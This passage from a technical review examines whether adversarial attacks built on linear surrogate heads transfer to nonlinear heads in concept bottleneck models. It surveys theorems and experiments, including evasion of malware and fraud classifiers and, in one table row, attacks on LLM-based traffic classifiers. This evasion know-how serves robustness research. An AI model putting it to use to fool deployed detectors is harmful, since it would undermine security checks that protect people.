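A random-noise baseline is especially important when there are few inputs. With K inputs, a random direction typically has an absolute alignment of about 1/√K with the gradient. This is 0.04 for 784 pixels, 0.18 for 30 transaction features and 0.32 for the 10 concepts in the knee model of Koh and colleagues. A surrogate with an alignment of 0.79 is therefore about 22 times as efficient as noise on the pixels but only 2.5 times as efficient on the 10 concepts. In a small CBM, a large random change could easily fool the head, so a high success rate alone would not show that the linear surrogate was useful. Fok and colleagues do not report how often random changes of 2.2 would have fooled the forest.

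These problems are common in transfer research. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, complain that researchers often do not compare attacks systematically or fairly. A rate such as Sridhar's "over 85%" is well within the range for linear surrogates, but so is a rate close to zero.

The table lists one main result from each test with a linear surrogate.

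| Test | Surrogate → target | Size of attack | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, ten digits | Logistic regression → decision tree | Up to 0.25 per pixel | Errors on images made for the surrogate | 87.42% |
| Demontis and colleagues, two digits | Strongly regularised linear SVM → neural networks | Length 2 over 784 pixels | Errors on all attacked images | 59–68% |
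| Demontis and colleagues, Android apps | Strongly regularised linear SVM → neural networks | Up to 30 added features | Missed apps among all attacked malicious apps | 84–90% |
| Fok and colleagues, card payments | Logistic regression → random forest | 2.2 on each of 30 features | Missed frauds among those that fooled the surrogate | 94% |
| *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* | Logistic regression → large language models | Limited changes to traffic features | Average attack success over eight combinations | 50.5% |

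## Can transfer from linear to nonlinear classifiers be guaranteed or ruled out?

No theorem can guarantee that an attack on an accurate linear model will fool every accurate nonlinear one, because counterexamples exist. Transfer is certain only under stronger assumptions about the data and the nonlinear model's training. For a given pair of heads, a short calculation can show that attacks below a certain size must fail.

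### Moving from one class average towards another

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) studies an attack that doesn't require a model. The attacker averages the inputs in each class, then moves an input along the difference between the two averages. In a CBM, this would mean moving a hawk's concept vector in the direction from the average hawk to the average crane.

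Whether this shift fools a nonlinear classifier depends partly on how it changes the classifier's features. Most nonlinear classifiers consist of a feature map, which turns the input into a new list of numbers (the features), and a linear layer applied to them. In an MLP head, the hidden layers are the feature map. Tramèr and colleagues split the change in the features into a forward part, which runs along the difference between the class averages in feature space, and a sideways part at right angles to it. They call the map "pseudo-linear" for this shift if the forward part is large enough compared with the sideways part. In that case, moving the concepts from hawk towards crane also moves the hidden units from hawk-like towards crane-like values, without changing much else.

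The theorem measures both parts in units of half the distance between the class averages of the features. Let Δ be the cosine of the angle between the linear layer's weights and the difference between those averages. If Δ is well above the classifier's error rate, the shift fools the classifier on at least some inputs when

average forward part ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ) / Δ) × average sideways part

The proof's limit on the sideways component is too low. If a weight vector of length 1 has a forward component of Δ, its sideways component can be as large as √(1 − Δ²), but the proof uses 1 − Δ. For Δ = 0.68, correcting this raises the multiplier from 0.47 to 1.08. The corrected condition is harder to meet, and Tramèr and colleagues do not report whether their nonlinear classifiers meet it.

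The theorem also doesn't cover the usual surrogate attack, which moves inputs along a linear model's weight vector. That vector can point in a rather different direction from the difference between the class averages. In the digits experiment below, the cosine between the two was 0.55, so to fool the linear model, a shift along the difference had to be about 1.8 times as long as the smallest successful attack.

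### Results on digits and apps

Tramèr and colleagues tested the shift, with a Euclidean length of 4, on images of the digits 3 and 7. The digits remained easy to read, though some had a faint "ghost" of the other digit.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Δ | Meets the published condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
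| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The fully connected network was almost as vulnerable as the linear model, which suggests that attacks may also transfer to the MLP heads in CBMs, since these are fully connected too. The convolutional network was less vulnerable but still misclassified 24% of the images, so failing the condition doesn't make a model safe.

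They also tested the shift on the DREBIN apps, each described by 1,000 yes-or-no features. After rounding, the shift changed fewer than 10 features per app on average. Accuracy fell from over 94% for both models to 65% for the linear model and 72% for the neural network. In a related test, flipping 10 random features did not increase the networks' error rate, so the direction of the shift mattered. An attacker who can only switch concepts on and off could therefore still benefit from knowing the class averages.

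### Why a longer attack is safer

Tramèr and colleagues used an existing method to search for attacks that don't switch any of the network's ReLUs, so the linear calculation is exact for that network. The method found such an attack for 93% of the digit images, but only 17% of these attacks fooled a second, deeper network, compared with 95% of attacks made with a single full gradient step.

An attack that is certain to work on one nonlinear head may therefore transfer badly to another. A likely reason is the length of the attack, since the restricted method may stop just past the first network's boundary, while the gradient step had a length of 5. In a separate measurement, one network's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the direction of attack, and a second network's boundary was within about 0.32 of the first, so an attack of length 5 would usually cross both.

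The boundaries of different types of model were also close together. For most pairs of models, including logistic regression and a neural network, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to either one. When the SVM was the source model, the gaps in the direction of attack were much larger. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this was because of how their SVM handled ten classes.

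A longer attack also tolerates larger errors in direction. They prove that if an attack on a linear head can move the input n times the distance to the boundary, then n² mutually perpendicular directions reach the boundary, provided the input has at least n² dimensions. An attack that can go twice the distance to the boundary therefore has four such directions instead of one. For the two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 successful directions per image on the first network, of which 25 also worked on the second. For two convolutional networks, they found an average of 15, of which only 2 transferred.

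### Accurate models with different weaknesses

Tramèr and colleagues also built a task on which transfer fails completely. They started with a linear and a quadratic model that each classified the digits 3 and 7 with over 98% accuracy. Gradient attacks of length 4 transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time.

They then gave two pixels in the centre of each image positive or negative values, with opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Neither pixel was informative alone, so the linear model ignored them and kept using the shape of the digit. The quadratic model could multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product identified the digit perfectly.

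Both models were still easy to fool, but with different changes. A standard gradient attack fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the centre pixels fooled the quadratic one. (Only one sign should change, because flipping both leaves their product the same.) Neither attack transferred, and fooling both required combining the two changes.

The same thing could happen in a CBM. Suppose cranes have long tails and hawks don't. Suppose also that every crane has exactly one of "curved beak" and "striped wings", while hawks have both or neither. A linear head can only use the tail, but an MLP could use the other two concepts instead. If it does, shortening a crane's tail will fool the linear head and have no effect on the MLP.

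Without the tail, a linear model has nothing to learn. If the four combinations of beak and stripes are equally common, the average hawk and the average crane are both at (0.5, 0.5). Giving "curved beak" any weight helps with one combination exactly as much as it hurts with another, so logistic regression sets both weights to zero. The attack formula then divides by zero. Shifting from one class average to the other doesn't work either, because the averages are the same.

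Imbalanced data gives the attack a direction, but moving in that direction may not fool a nonlinear head. Suppose 30% of the birds have neither concept, 20% have both, and 25% have each one alone. Logistic regression then gives both concepts a weight of about 0.41 and classifies 80% of the birds correctly. For a hawk at (0, 0), the attack raises both concepts to about 0.45. Raising both equally, by any amount, never changes the prediction of the two-concept XOR head described earlier. The attack therefore fails, even though the linear model is fairly accurate and the XOR head is perfectly accurate.

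### Directions that transfer one way only

In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) ask only whether moving an input in the attack's direction eventually changes the prediction, with no limit on the step's length.

They prove that some direction always transfers between linear classifiers. The maximum-margin classifier is the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the training points. Its weights point from a weighted average of one class to a weighted average of the other. Any linear classifier that gets all the training points right gives the second average a higher score than the first, so moving in this direction raises its score too.

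A ReLU network with perfect training accuracy can be immune to the same direction. Charles and colleagues use three training points: (−1, 1) and (1, 1) with label +1, and (0, −1) with label −1. The maximum-margin classifier predicts +1 when the second coordinate is positive, so its attack on (0, −1) increases that coordinate. The network printed in their appendix actually gives all three points the same label, but a small correction fixes the example. Let

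f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − 1/2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1/2)

and predict +1 when f(x) is positive, which happens when x₁ is above 1/2 or below −1/2. This network classifies all three points correctly but ignores the second coordinate, so the linear attack never fools it.

The direction (1, 2), which leads from (0, −1) to (1, 1), works on both models. The attack reaches both boundaries halfway, at (0.5, 0), and going slightly further changes both predictions.

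Charles and colleagues generalise this to two-layer ReLU networks whose output weights are all zero or positive. The direction from any training point labelled −1 to any training point labelled +1 fools every linear classifier or network of this kind that classifies the training data correctly.

Their proof wrongly assumes that this direction leads towards every face of the region labelled −1, but the theorem can be proved another way. The network's score is higher at the second training point than at the first, so at least one hidden unit with a positive output weight increases in this direction. Far enough along, that unit is active and its output keeps rising. No other unit can cancel this effect, because none has a negative output weight, so the score eventually passes the threshold wherever the attack started.

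The restrictions limit what this implies for CBMs:

- In an ordinary MLP head, some hidden units favour the crane and others favour the hawk, so the margin has output weights of both signs.
- The theorem covers only attacks that start from the label −1.
- The step may have to be so long that concept values leave the range from 0 to 1.

Copying all the concept values of a correctly classified crane, as described earlier, is a special case that always works, whatever the kind of head. It doesn't need a surrogate, but it may have to change many concepts.

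### Fifty linear models against fifty networks

Charles and colleagues also tested transfer in both directions. They trained 50 linear SVMs and 50 neural networks to recognise ten digits, each on 10,000 randomly chosen images. For each model, they attacked 1,000 test images, changing each pixel by at most a set amount between 0.01 and 0.40.

Attacks computed for the SVMs did only slightly better than random noise against the networks. Attacks computed for the networks did much better than noise against the SVMs, though not as well as attacks computed for other SVMs. Charles and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer more easily to models with simpler boundaries.

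This seems to conflict with the success of Demontis and colleagues' best linear surrogate against neural networks. But that surrogate was strongly regularised, and Charles and colleagues do not report how strongly they regularised their SVMs. They also used PyTorch's standard example network, which is convolutional, and Tramèr and colleagues found that a convolutional network resisted the class-average shift best. The asymmetry may therefore depend more on the particular models than on a general difference between linear and nonlinear ones.

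### Guarantees that depend on training

Later theorems avoid some of these restrictions by considering only the networks that training produces. To see why this matters, suppose the data form 16 clusters in a 400-dimensional space, with eight in each class. The cluster centres all have length 20 and are at right angles to one another, so any two are about 28 apart.

An accurate linear classifier can have weights equal to the sum of one class's centres minus the sum of the other's. Its boundary is only 5 away from each centre, because a small step towards all the opposing clusters at once changes its prediction.

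A ReLU network can avoid this weakness by using one hidden unit for each cluster and keeping that unit off elsewhere. The network is as accurate as the linear classifier on the cluster centres, but an attack in the linear classifier's direction needs a length of 40 instead of 5 to fool it. Accuracy alone therefore can't guarantee transfer, even on such tidy data.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that ordinary training doesn't find the robust network. They consider two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the training loss gets low enough, the network approaches a solution that can be fooled on nearly all new inputs by moving them along the linear classifier's direction. The distance they must move is at most a constant times their distance to the linear classifier's boundary.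 The same attack works on every network that training could produce, regardless of width, and the output weights can be positive or negative.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, had already proved a similar result for training points. Their attack direction is the sum of the points in one class minus the sum of the points in the other. When the classes are the same size, it matches the direction Tramèr and colleagues used, the difference between class averages. In experiments, a single perturbation fooled the networks on at least 92% of the training points, even with more data than the theorem allows. The result was almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 hidden units.

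These theorems are the strongest support for transfer from linear to nonlinear models, but their assumptions don't fit most concept data. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues requires training points to be nearly perpendicular to each other and, with 312 inputs, allows at most 104 points. The theorem of Frei and colleagues allows more points but requires well-separated clusters. With 312 inputs and just two clusters, it limits the noise in each input to a standard deviation of about 0.034, where a typical value has size 1. Concept vectors for different birds also share many values, so they are rarely close to perpendicular.

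The granularity of the training labels also matters. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that a network trained on two broad classes learns roughly the average of each class's clusters, which makes it behave much like a linear model. If the labels instead identify each cluster, the network learns the clusters separately and withstands much larger changes to its input. In experiments on digits and small photographs, networks trained with ten labels were also more robust on a two-class task than networks trained with two. A CBM head trained to separate "waterbirds" from "land birds" may therefore be more vulnerable to a linear attack than one trained to identify every species, although the theorem assumes far more dimensions than any CBM has concepts.

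In one special case, the trained network is exactly linear. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies networks of leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope where ordinary ReLUs are flat. With small initial weights, these networks almost always converge to the maximum-margin linear classifier, so an attack on that classifier would transfer perfectly. The result requires linearly separable data in which each training point has a mirror image with the opposite label. In a CBM, the mirror-image condition would mean that reversing all of a hawk's concepts produces a crane.

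Even a small change to the activation function can break this result. *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers* (2021) compares two networks, each of which outputs the difference between two hidden units that take one input each. With leaky ReLUs, the output is positive exactly when the first input is larger than the second, so the boundary is a straight line. With ordinary ReLUs, the output is zero whenever both inputs are negative, and the boundary is no longer straight. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) conjectures that training with a polynomial version of the ReLU produces robust networks on data where ordinary ReLU networks are fragile.

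### Shared attacks that may be hard to find

Other theorems show that a shared attack exists without showing that it can be found using a linear model. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) assumes that a smooth generator produces the data from random numbers, and proves that any two accurate classifiers then share some adversarial changes. This is compatible with the failure on the altered digits, where neither attack fooled both models alone but the two combined did.

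*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all sufficiently small defenders or a defence that withstands all sufficiently small attackers. The winning side needs roughly the square of the other side's computing resources. However, the attacker can choose entirely new inputs instead of slightly changing a given one, and the theorem doesn't establish which kind of attack a particular task has, so it gives no assurance that an attack on a linear head that takes little compute will work.

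*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a more direct guarantee, which limits how badly an attack can do on the target models. The limit depends partly on how well the attack works on the surrogates, including after small changes to the attacked input. It also depends on how differently the surrogates and targets behave on attacked inputs. When the surrogate is linear and the target is an MLP, the attacker doesn't know that difference.

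### When an attack must fail

Ruling out transfer for small attacks is often easier than guaranteeing it for large ones. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) builds on an earlier upper bound on transfer, which applies when two models have smooth losses and dissimilar gradients. A similar argument works for the margins of two heads.

Suppose a linear surrogate and a nonlinear head have starting margins m₁ and m₂ and gradients g₁ and g₂. A change δ raises the surrogate's margin by g₁ · δ and the nonlinear head's by at most g₂ · δ + (H/2)‖δ‖². To fool both, these increases must add up to at least |m₁| + |m₂|. No change of length ε or less can therefore fool both heads if

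ε‖g₁ + g₂‖ + (H/2)ε² < |m₁| + |m₂|

If both margins are −0.9 and both gradients have length 3, each linear estimate of the distance is 0.3. If the gradients are also at right angles and H is 0, no change shorter than 0.42 fools both heads. If H is 2 instead, the limit falls to 0.39, because curvature might help the attacker.

For an attack that simply follows the surrogate's gradient, there is a sharper test. The attack must fail if

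m₂ + ε‖g₂‖ cos θ + (H/2)ε² < 0

where cos θ is the gradient alignment. Take the earlier hawk, the surrogate that relies only on the beak, and a nonlinear head with H = 2. The alignment is 2/3, so lowering "curved beak" by less than 0.38 can't change the head's prediction from hawk to crane. By the earlier condition, lowering it by slightly more than 0.68 is certain to put the crane ahead of the hawk. Between these values, the result depends on how the head actually curves, and the attacker has to try it.

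## Which properties of the concepts and the task help or hinder transfer?

Attacks should transfer best from a linear head to a nonlinear one when concept values are continuous, each concept counts separately towards the class, and the values contain no class information beyond what the concepts' names suggest. Experiments show that each of these properties affects how heads behave, but none of the experiments below varies one of them and measures how often a linear head's attacks fool a nonlinear head. Their effects on transfer are therefore inferred rather than measured.

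### Whole flips instead of small steps

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "soft" CBMs, which pass probabilities to the head, from "hard" CBMs, which first round each concept to 0 or 1. The smallest attack on a soft CBM moves the earlier hawk from (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.3, 0.8), a distance of 0.3. A hard CBM rounds both vectors to (1, 0, 1), so the attack has no effect.

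After rounding, the crane trails by 0.5, and the attacker has to switch at least one concept completely. Switching on the stripes concept raises the crane's margin by 1, which is enough to put the crane ahead. But this change has a Euclidean length of 1, and flipping n concepts has a length of √n.

Sridhar's condition requires the change to be much shorter than 1, and even a single flip is too long. With a curvature bound of 2, the worst-case error of the linear prediction is 0.09 for the soft attack but 1 for one flip. If a nonlinear head has the same margin and slopes at (1, 0, 1) as the linear one, the linear prediction is that adding stripes raises the margin by 1, but the true effect could be zero. Removing the curved beak is predicted to raise it by 2, so the true effect is at least 1 and the crane is certain to overtake the hawk. With hard concepts, it is therefore safer to flip one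 influential concept than several weak ones.

When a nonlinear head's margin is linear in each concept while the others stay fixed, the slopes predict the effect of a single flip exactly. This is true of the XOR head described earlier, where the prediction fails only when the attacker flips both concepts.

An attacker with access to a hard CBM's head doesn't need gradients, because with 112 concepts there are only 112 single flips and 6,216 pairs to try. Surrogate attacks can still work when concepts can only switch between 0 and 1, as the earlier test on Android apps showed.

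### Concepts that count only in combination

When several concepts flip at once, the margin changes by the sum of their separate effects plus any interactions between them. A linear head can represent only the separate effects. With n flips there are n separate effects but n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could interact, so even weak interactions can add up.

Suppose the crane trails by 0.8, each flip alone raises the margin by 0.3, and each pair of flips interacts to lower it by 0.05. Three flips would be enough under the linear prediction, but they raise the margin by only 0.75. Four flips raise it by 0.9 and succeed. Ten flips raise it by only 0.75 and fail, because the 45 pairwise interactions cancel most of the separate effects.

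The accuracy of linear and nonlinear heads gives a rough idea of how much interactions matter in practice. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, trained both kinds of head on the same concept values:

| Dataset | Linear head | Nonlinear head | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 68.59% | 69.02% | 0.4 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 (artificial scenes, 3 classes) | 95.44% | 98.13% | 2.7 |
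| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 75.42% | 79.29% | 3.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (artificial scenes, 7 classes) | 89.12% | 97.83% | 8.7 |
| COCOLogic (photographs sorted by logical rules) | 58.84% | 70.09% | 11.3 |

The gap between the two heads is largest where classes are defined by combinations of objects. On COCOLogic, the heads must disagree on at least 11% of images before any attack, so a surrogate is more likely to have learned the wrong slopes on COCOLogic than on ImageNet.

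The gaps are only a rough guide. A nonlinear head can also do better because its response to a single concept can be curved. In the artificial scenes, the concepts describe a set of objects in no fixed order, which separately makes the task harder for a linear head. A small gap also doesn't show that two heads respond similarly to an attack.

Parisini and colleagues isolated the effect of nonlinear tasks more cleanly. They trained linear heads on the true concept labels of three artificial datasets, then added nonlinear terms to the rules that define the classes. Accuracy fell from 100% to 69%, 81% and 86%.

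### Why bird species need no interactions

On the bird photographs used in much of the research on CBMs, a linear head reaches 100% accuracy when it receives the true concept labels, because of how the labels are prepared. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) points out that the standard version of the dataset takes a majority vote within each species, so every bird of the same species gets the same 112 labels, even if its tail isn't visible in the photograph.

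A head can then give each species one point for each matching label. This head is linear, and the correct species always gets 112 points. Every other species gets fewer, as long as no two species have identical labels.

The task therefore never requires a head to combine concepts, which favours transfer from linear heads. A high transfer rate on these birds would be weak evidence about transfer on a task that does, such as COCOLogic. Even on the birds, transfer isn't guaranteed, because a nonlinear head could still learn interactions between concepts that the task doesn't require.

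### Heads that add up separate effects

Some nonlinear heads can't represent interactions between concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes neural additive models, which apply a separate small network to each concept and add up the outputs.

When concepts are hard (0 or 1), each concept's small network in an additive head has only two possible outputs. A single weight can reproduce the difference between them, so a linear head can match the additive head exactly. If the linear surrogate learns those weights, every attack transfers.

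With soft concepts, an additive head can still be nonlinear in each concept. If the output for "long tail" is zero at 0 and at 1 but high at 0.5, a surrogate trained on the true 0/1 concept labels gives the tail no weight, although setting it to 0.5 could change the prediction. This problem disappears if each output only rises or only falls as its concept increases. Pushing every concept fully in its favourable direction then gives the highest margin that any concept vector can reach. A surrogate that gets all the signs right can therefore find a successful attack whenever one exists, although the attack may be much larger than necessary.

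### Class information hidden in the exact values

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines a concept layer as "leaking" when it passes on information about the class that the concept labels don't contain. Suppose hawks and cranes all have grey backs, so the label for "grey back" is 1 for both. During joint training, the encoder could learn to output about 0.88 for hawks and 0.97 for cranes. Both round to 1, but the head can use the difference to tell the species apart.

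A linear surrogate trained on the true labels learns nothing from "grey back", because the label never varies. One trained on the encoder's outputs can use the difference between the two classes' outputs by giving that concept a large weight. However, it would miss a more complicated pattern, such as outputs of about 0.90 for cranes and either 0.82 or 0.97 for hawks, because only a nonlinear head can pick out the middle range.

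Leakage affects direct and surrogate attacks differently. The hawk has a margin of −0.9 and slopes of (−2, 1, 2). If leakage gives "grey back" a slope of 4, the full gradient has length 5, so without curvature a direct attack needs a change of only 0.18. A surrogate attack that ignores "grey back" still needs 0.3, as before. Gradient alignment falls to 0.6, but only because the direct attack has improved.

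The surrogate attack works less well if the head uses the leaked information instead of the named concepts. If the other three slopes shrink to a third, the attack needs a change of 0.9, which would raise "long tail" to 1.2, outside the permitted range.

Parisini and colleagues found that accuracy can hide this kind of substitution. They compared two soft CBMs trained on images of simple 3D shapes, one with a weaker penalty for wrong concepts than the other. Both predicted the concepts and the classes almost perfectly. When given the true concept values, the first model's head was as accurate as a head trained on those values, but the second's was 67 percentage points less accurate.

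A linear head trained on the true labels is perfectly accurate on this task, so it would agree with the second CBM's head on only about a third of the true concept vectors. An attacker who used it as a surrogate would be attacking a very different function, even though both models appear perfectly accurate in ordinary use. This is the strongest experimental reason to expect leakage to hinder transfer, although Parisini and colleagues did not test attacks.

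### When leakage is likely

Parisini and colleagues identify several causes of leakage, including an incomplete set of concepts. When they removed a large share of the concepts, leakage increased in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared. Training then favored an encoder that passed the missing information through the remaining concepts.

Using a linear head on a nonlinear task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. The head can't combine the concepts nonlinearly, so training pushes the encoder to put those combinations into the concept values. A linear surrogate trained on that encoder's outputs might then approximate a nonlinear head quite well, while one trained on the true labels would not.

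Leakage can occur even with a linear head. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports strong leakage in a label-free CBM, a type that scores its concepts with pretrained models instead of human labels and usually has a linear head. The paper used two tests. Shuffling the concepts should reduce accuracy to chance if the head relies on their meaning, and replacing predicted concepts with true ones should not reduce accuracy.

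*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the concepts are mathematically redundant. If the encoder applies a linear map to an image's features and the head is also linear, the two combine into a single linear map. The paper proposes using a nonlinear encoder to fix this.

Hard concepts prevent this kind of leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding concepts as an ad hoc limit on the information that reaches the head. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in hard CBMs. But when Opsahl and Antun rounded the concepts of an ordinary CBM for birds, its accuracy fell substantially. Hard concepts therefore make it easier for a surrogate to learn what the head relies on, but harder for the attacker to make a small change.

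Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against removing all leakage, because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete and an accurate model then needs some. In his view, leakage can be "benign" if training also penalises wrong class predictions when every concept has its true value. A head trained this way has to use the named concepts properly as well as the leaked information. Attacks computed on a surrogate trained on true labels should therefore transfer better to it than to an ordinary leaky head, although nobody seems to have tested this.

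### Information outside the concept values

Some models give the head more than one number per concept. In a concept embedding model, the encoder produces two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the head receives their average, weighted by the concept's probability. These vectors can contain a lot of extra information. Parisini and colleagues note that removing up to 90% of the concepts from a concept embedding model for bird classification left its accuracy almost unchanged.

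If the head is linear and the attacker changes only the probabilities, the margin for any one image is linear in those probabilities, so a local-gradient attack is exact. But the slopes depend on the vectors, which differ between images. "Curved beak" might count strongly against "crane" in one photograph and hardly at all in another, and a surrogate with one fixed weight per concept can't match both.

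Other models include a side channel, a connection that carries information from the image to the head without passing through the concepts. An attack on the concept values doesn't change this information. If the side channel lowers the crane's score by 5 and the concepts can raise it by at most 4, no concept-space attack can succeed, regardless of which surrogate is used to compute it. Strictly speaking, these models are not CBMs, because the concepts alone don't determine the class.

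### Changing the class but not the concepts

Opsahl and Antun developed hybrid models with side channels of this kind, but they tested their attack on ordinary CBMs. The number of weights they report for the bird model matches a head with one hidden layer of 112 units, so the head was probably nonlinear.

The attack changes an image step by step to make the model misclassify it. At each step, it checks whether any concept is close to crossing the 0.5 threshold. If so, it weakens or reverses the pixel changes that push the concept towards that threshold. The attack succeeds only if the class changes and every concept stays on the same side of 0.5. The baseline is ordinary PGD, which ignores the concepts.

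| Dataset | Concept-preserving attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| Artificial shapes, 10 classes and 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| Artificial shapes, 21 classes and 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

A user who saw only "present" or "absent" for each concept would get the same explanation for two different classes. An ordinary CBM has no side channel, so the change must have reached the head through the exact concept values. The attack could not work on a hard CBM, because its head would receive the same input before and after the attack.

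The result is compatible with leakage but doesn't prove it. The smallest attack on the hawk, from (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.3, 0.8), also keeps every concept on the same side of 0.5, yet it fools a linear head that uses no hidden information.

The higher success rate on birds fits the idea that leakage helps the attack. The bird models had learned the concepts badly, with 15 or more mistakes in about half of the images, while the shape models had learned them well. But the datasets also differ in the number of classes and concepts, and Opsahl and Antun did not measure leakage in these models or test the attacked images on a second head.

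### Similar classes

When two species have similar concept labels, they are easier to confuse, and an attack on one head is more likely to work on another. Suppose a hawk and a crane differ in only two of their true labels. Replacing the hawk's values with the crane's fools any head that classifies both birds correctly, and the change has a Euclidean distance of only 1.4. If the species differ in 30 labels, the distance is 5.5. An attack that stops short of the crane's values produces a mixture of the two birds, which two accurate heads may classify differently.

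For soft concepts, the effect of class similarity is less clear. Similar classes tend to have a smaller margin between them, which makes a gradient step more reliable, but they may also have smaller slopes, which makes the step less reliable.

Zhang and colleagues tested how class similarity affects robustness. They flipped random concepts in their image generator and compared an ordinary classifier with a post-hoc CBM, which adds a concept layer to a trained network. They used only images on which the two models originally agreed.

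On RIVAL-10, a photo dataset of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, single flips never changed either classifier's prediction. Zhang and colleagues then added ten classes that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ten. The table shows how often flips changed the predictions when both classifiers used a DenseNet-161 network.

| Concepts flipped | Similar classes: ordinary / CBM | Dissimilar classes: ordinary / CBM |
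|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% / 9.1% | 0.2% / 0.3% |
| 5 | 9.5% / 14.0% | 5.3% / 7.1% |
| 7 | 10.1% / 16.3% | 14.5% / 17.3% |
| 10 | 14.1% / 22.2% | 35.5% / 38.4% |

Zhang and colleagues call class similarity the dominant factor in how the two classifiers differ, and say that dissimilar classes are generally more robust. Their table supports this for up to five flips, but dissimilar classes were less robust with seven or more. They also suggest that concept bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar. With ResNet-50 and five similar classes added, five flips changed the CBM's predictions less often than the ordinary classifier's (10.5% against 13.8%), but with DenseNet-161 and ten similar classes, the CBM did worse.

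### Random flips and deliberate attacks

For birds, one random flip changed 42.7% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 45.0% of the CBM's. Five flips changed 77.7% and 80.1%, and only this difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

If these rates roughly held for a random flip in a CBM's own concept layer, an attack with a 50% transfer rate would be barely better than chance on the birds but very effective on the original RIVAL-10 classes. The comparison is only approximate, because one flip in the generator can change many values in the classifier. On the birds, one flip moved the CBM's concept vector by 1.87 on average.

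Zhang and colleagues' gradient-based attacks, described earlier, changed either the generator's random input or its concepts. The table shows how many predictions for generated birds stayed correct.

| What the attack changed | Size limit | Ordinary classifier | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's random input | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| The generator's random input | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| The generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
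| The generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The CBM's disadvantage in the last row is small and could easily be due to chance if the test used 200 images, as the other experiments did.

All these experiments measure robustness, not transfer from a linear head to a nonlinear one, and post-hoc CBMs usually have linear heads. The results suggest that a transfer rate measured on one set of classes may not apply to another, but they don't show whether a nonlinear head would raise or lower that rate. Zhang and colleagues warn that the results may also differ for real photographs and for CBMs trained end to end.

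### More concepts

A larger vocabulary could help or hinder transfer. Adding concepts to an incomplete set should reduce leakage, which helps a surrogate trained on true labels. But if several concepts identify the same class, a linear head may rely on some of them and a nonlinear head on others.

In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), heads restricted to logical rules became less accurate on two image datasets as the number of concepts grew, while more flexible heads became more accurate. With many concepts, attacks computed on a surrogate head may therefore transfer poorly to a rule-based head, even if both heads are accurate with few concepts.

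Zhang and colleagues compared vocabularies of 18, 27 and 36 concepts on the original RIVAL-10 classes, using a language model to suggest the extra ones. Ten random flips had these effects:

| Concepts in the vocabulary | Ordinary classifier's predictions changed | CBM's predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79% | 5.74% |
| 27 | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 2.65% | 3.11% |

Both classifiers were most fragile with 27 concepts and least fragile with 36. Flipping ten concepts changes more than half of an 18-concept vocabulary but just over a quarter of a 36-concept one. This could explain the low rates with 36 concepts, but not the rise from 18 to 27.

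The ordinary classifier has no concept layer, yet its rates rose and fell in the same way as the CBM's, so most of the pattern must come from how the generator turns flipped concepts into pictures. The differences between the two classifiers are much smaller, and with 18 and 27 concepts they are well within the variation between repeated tests. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that some of the 27 concepts were redundant, so the CBM could ignore changes to them, while the 36 included more that were correlated or unevenly useful.

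## Does the attack still transfer when the attacker can change only the image?

An image attack can transfer between two heads, but how well it transfers depends partly on the encoder. Some concepts are easier to change through the pixels than others, so the smallest image change that fools a head usually doesn't produce the smallest concept change that would fool it. Fooling two heads on the same encoder with one altered image may therefore be easier or harder than fooling them with one altered concept vector. The experiments below show how easily images can alter concepts, but none of them tests a nonlinear head on an image attack computed through a linear one.

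### From pixels to concepts

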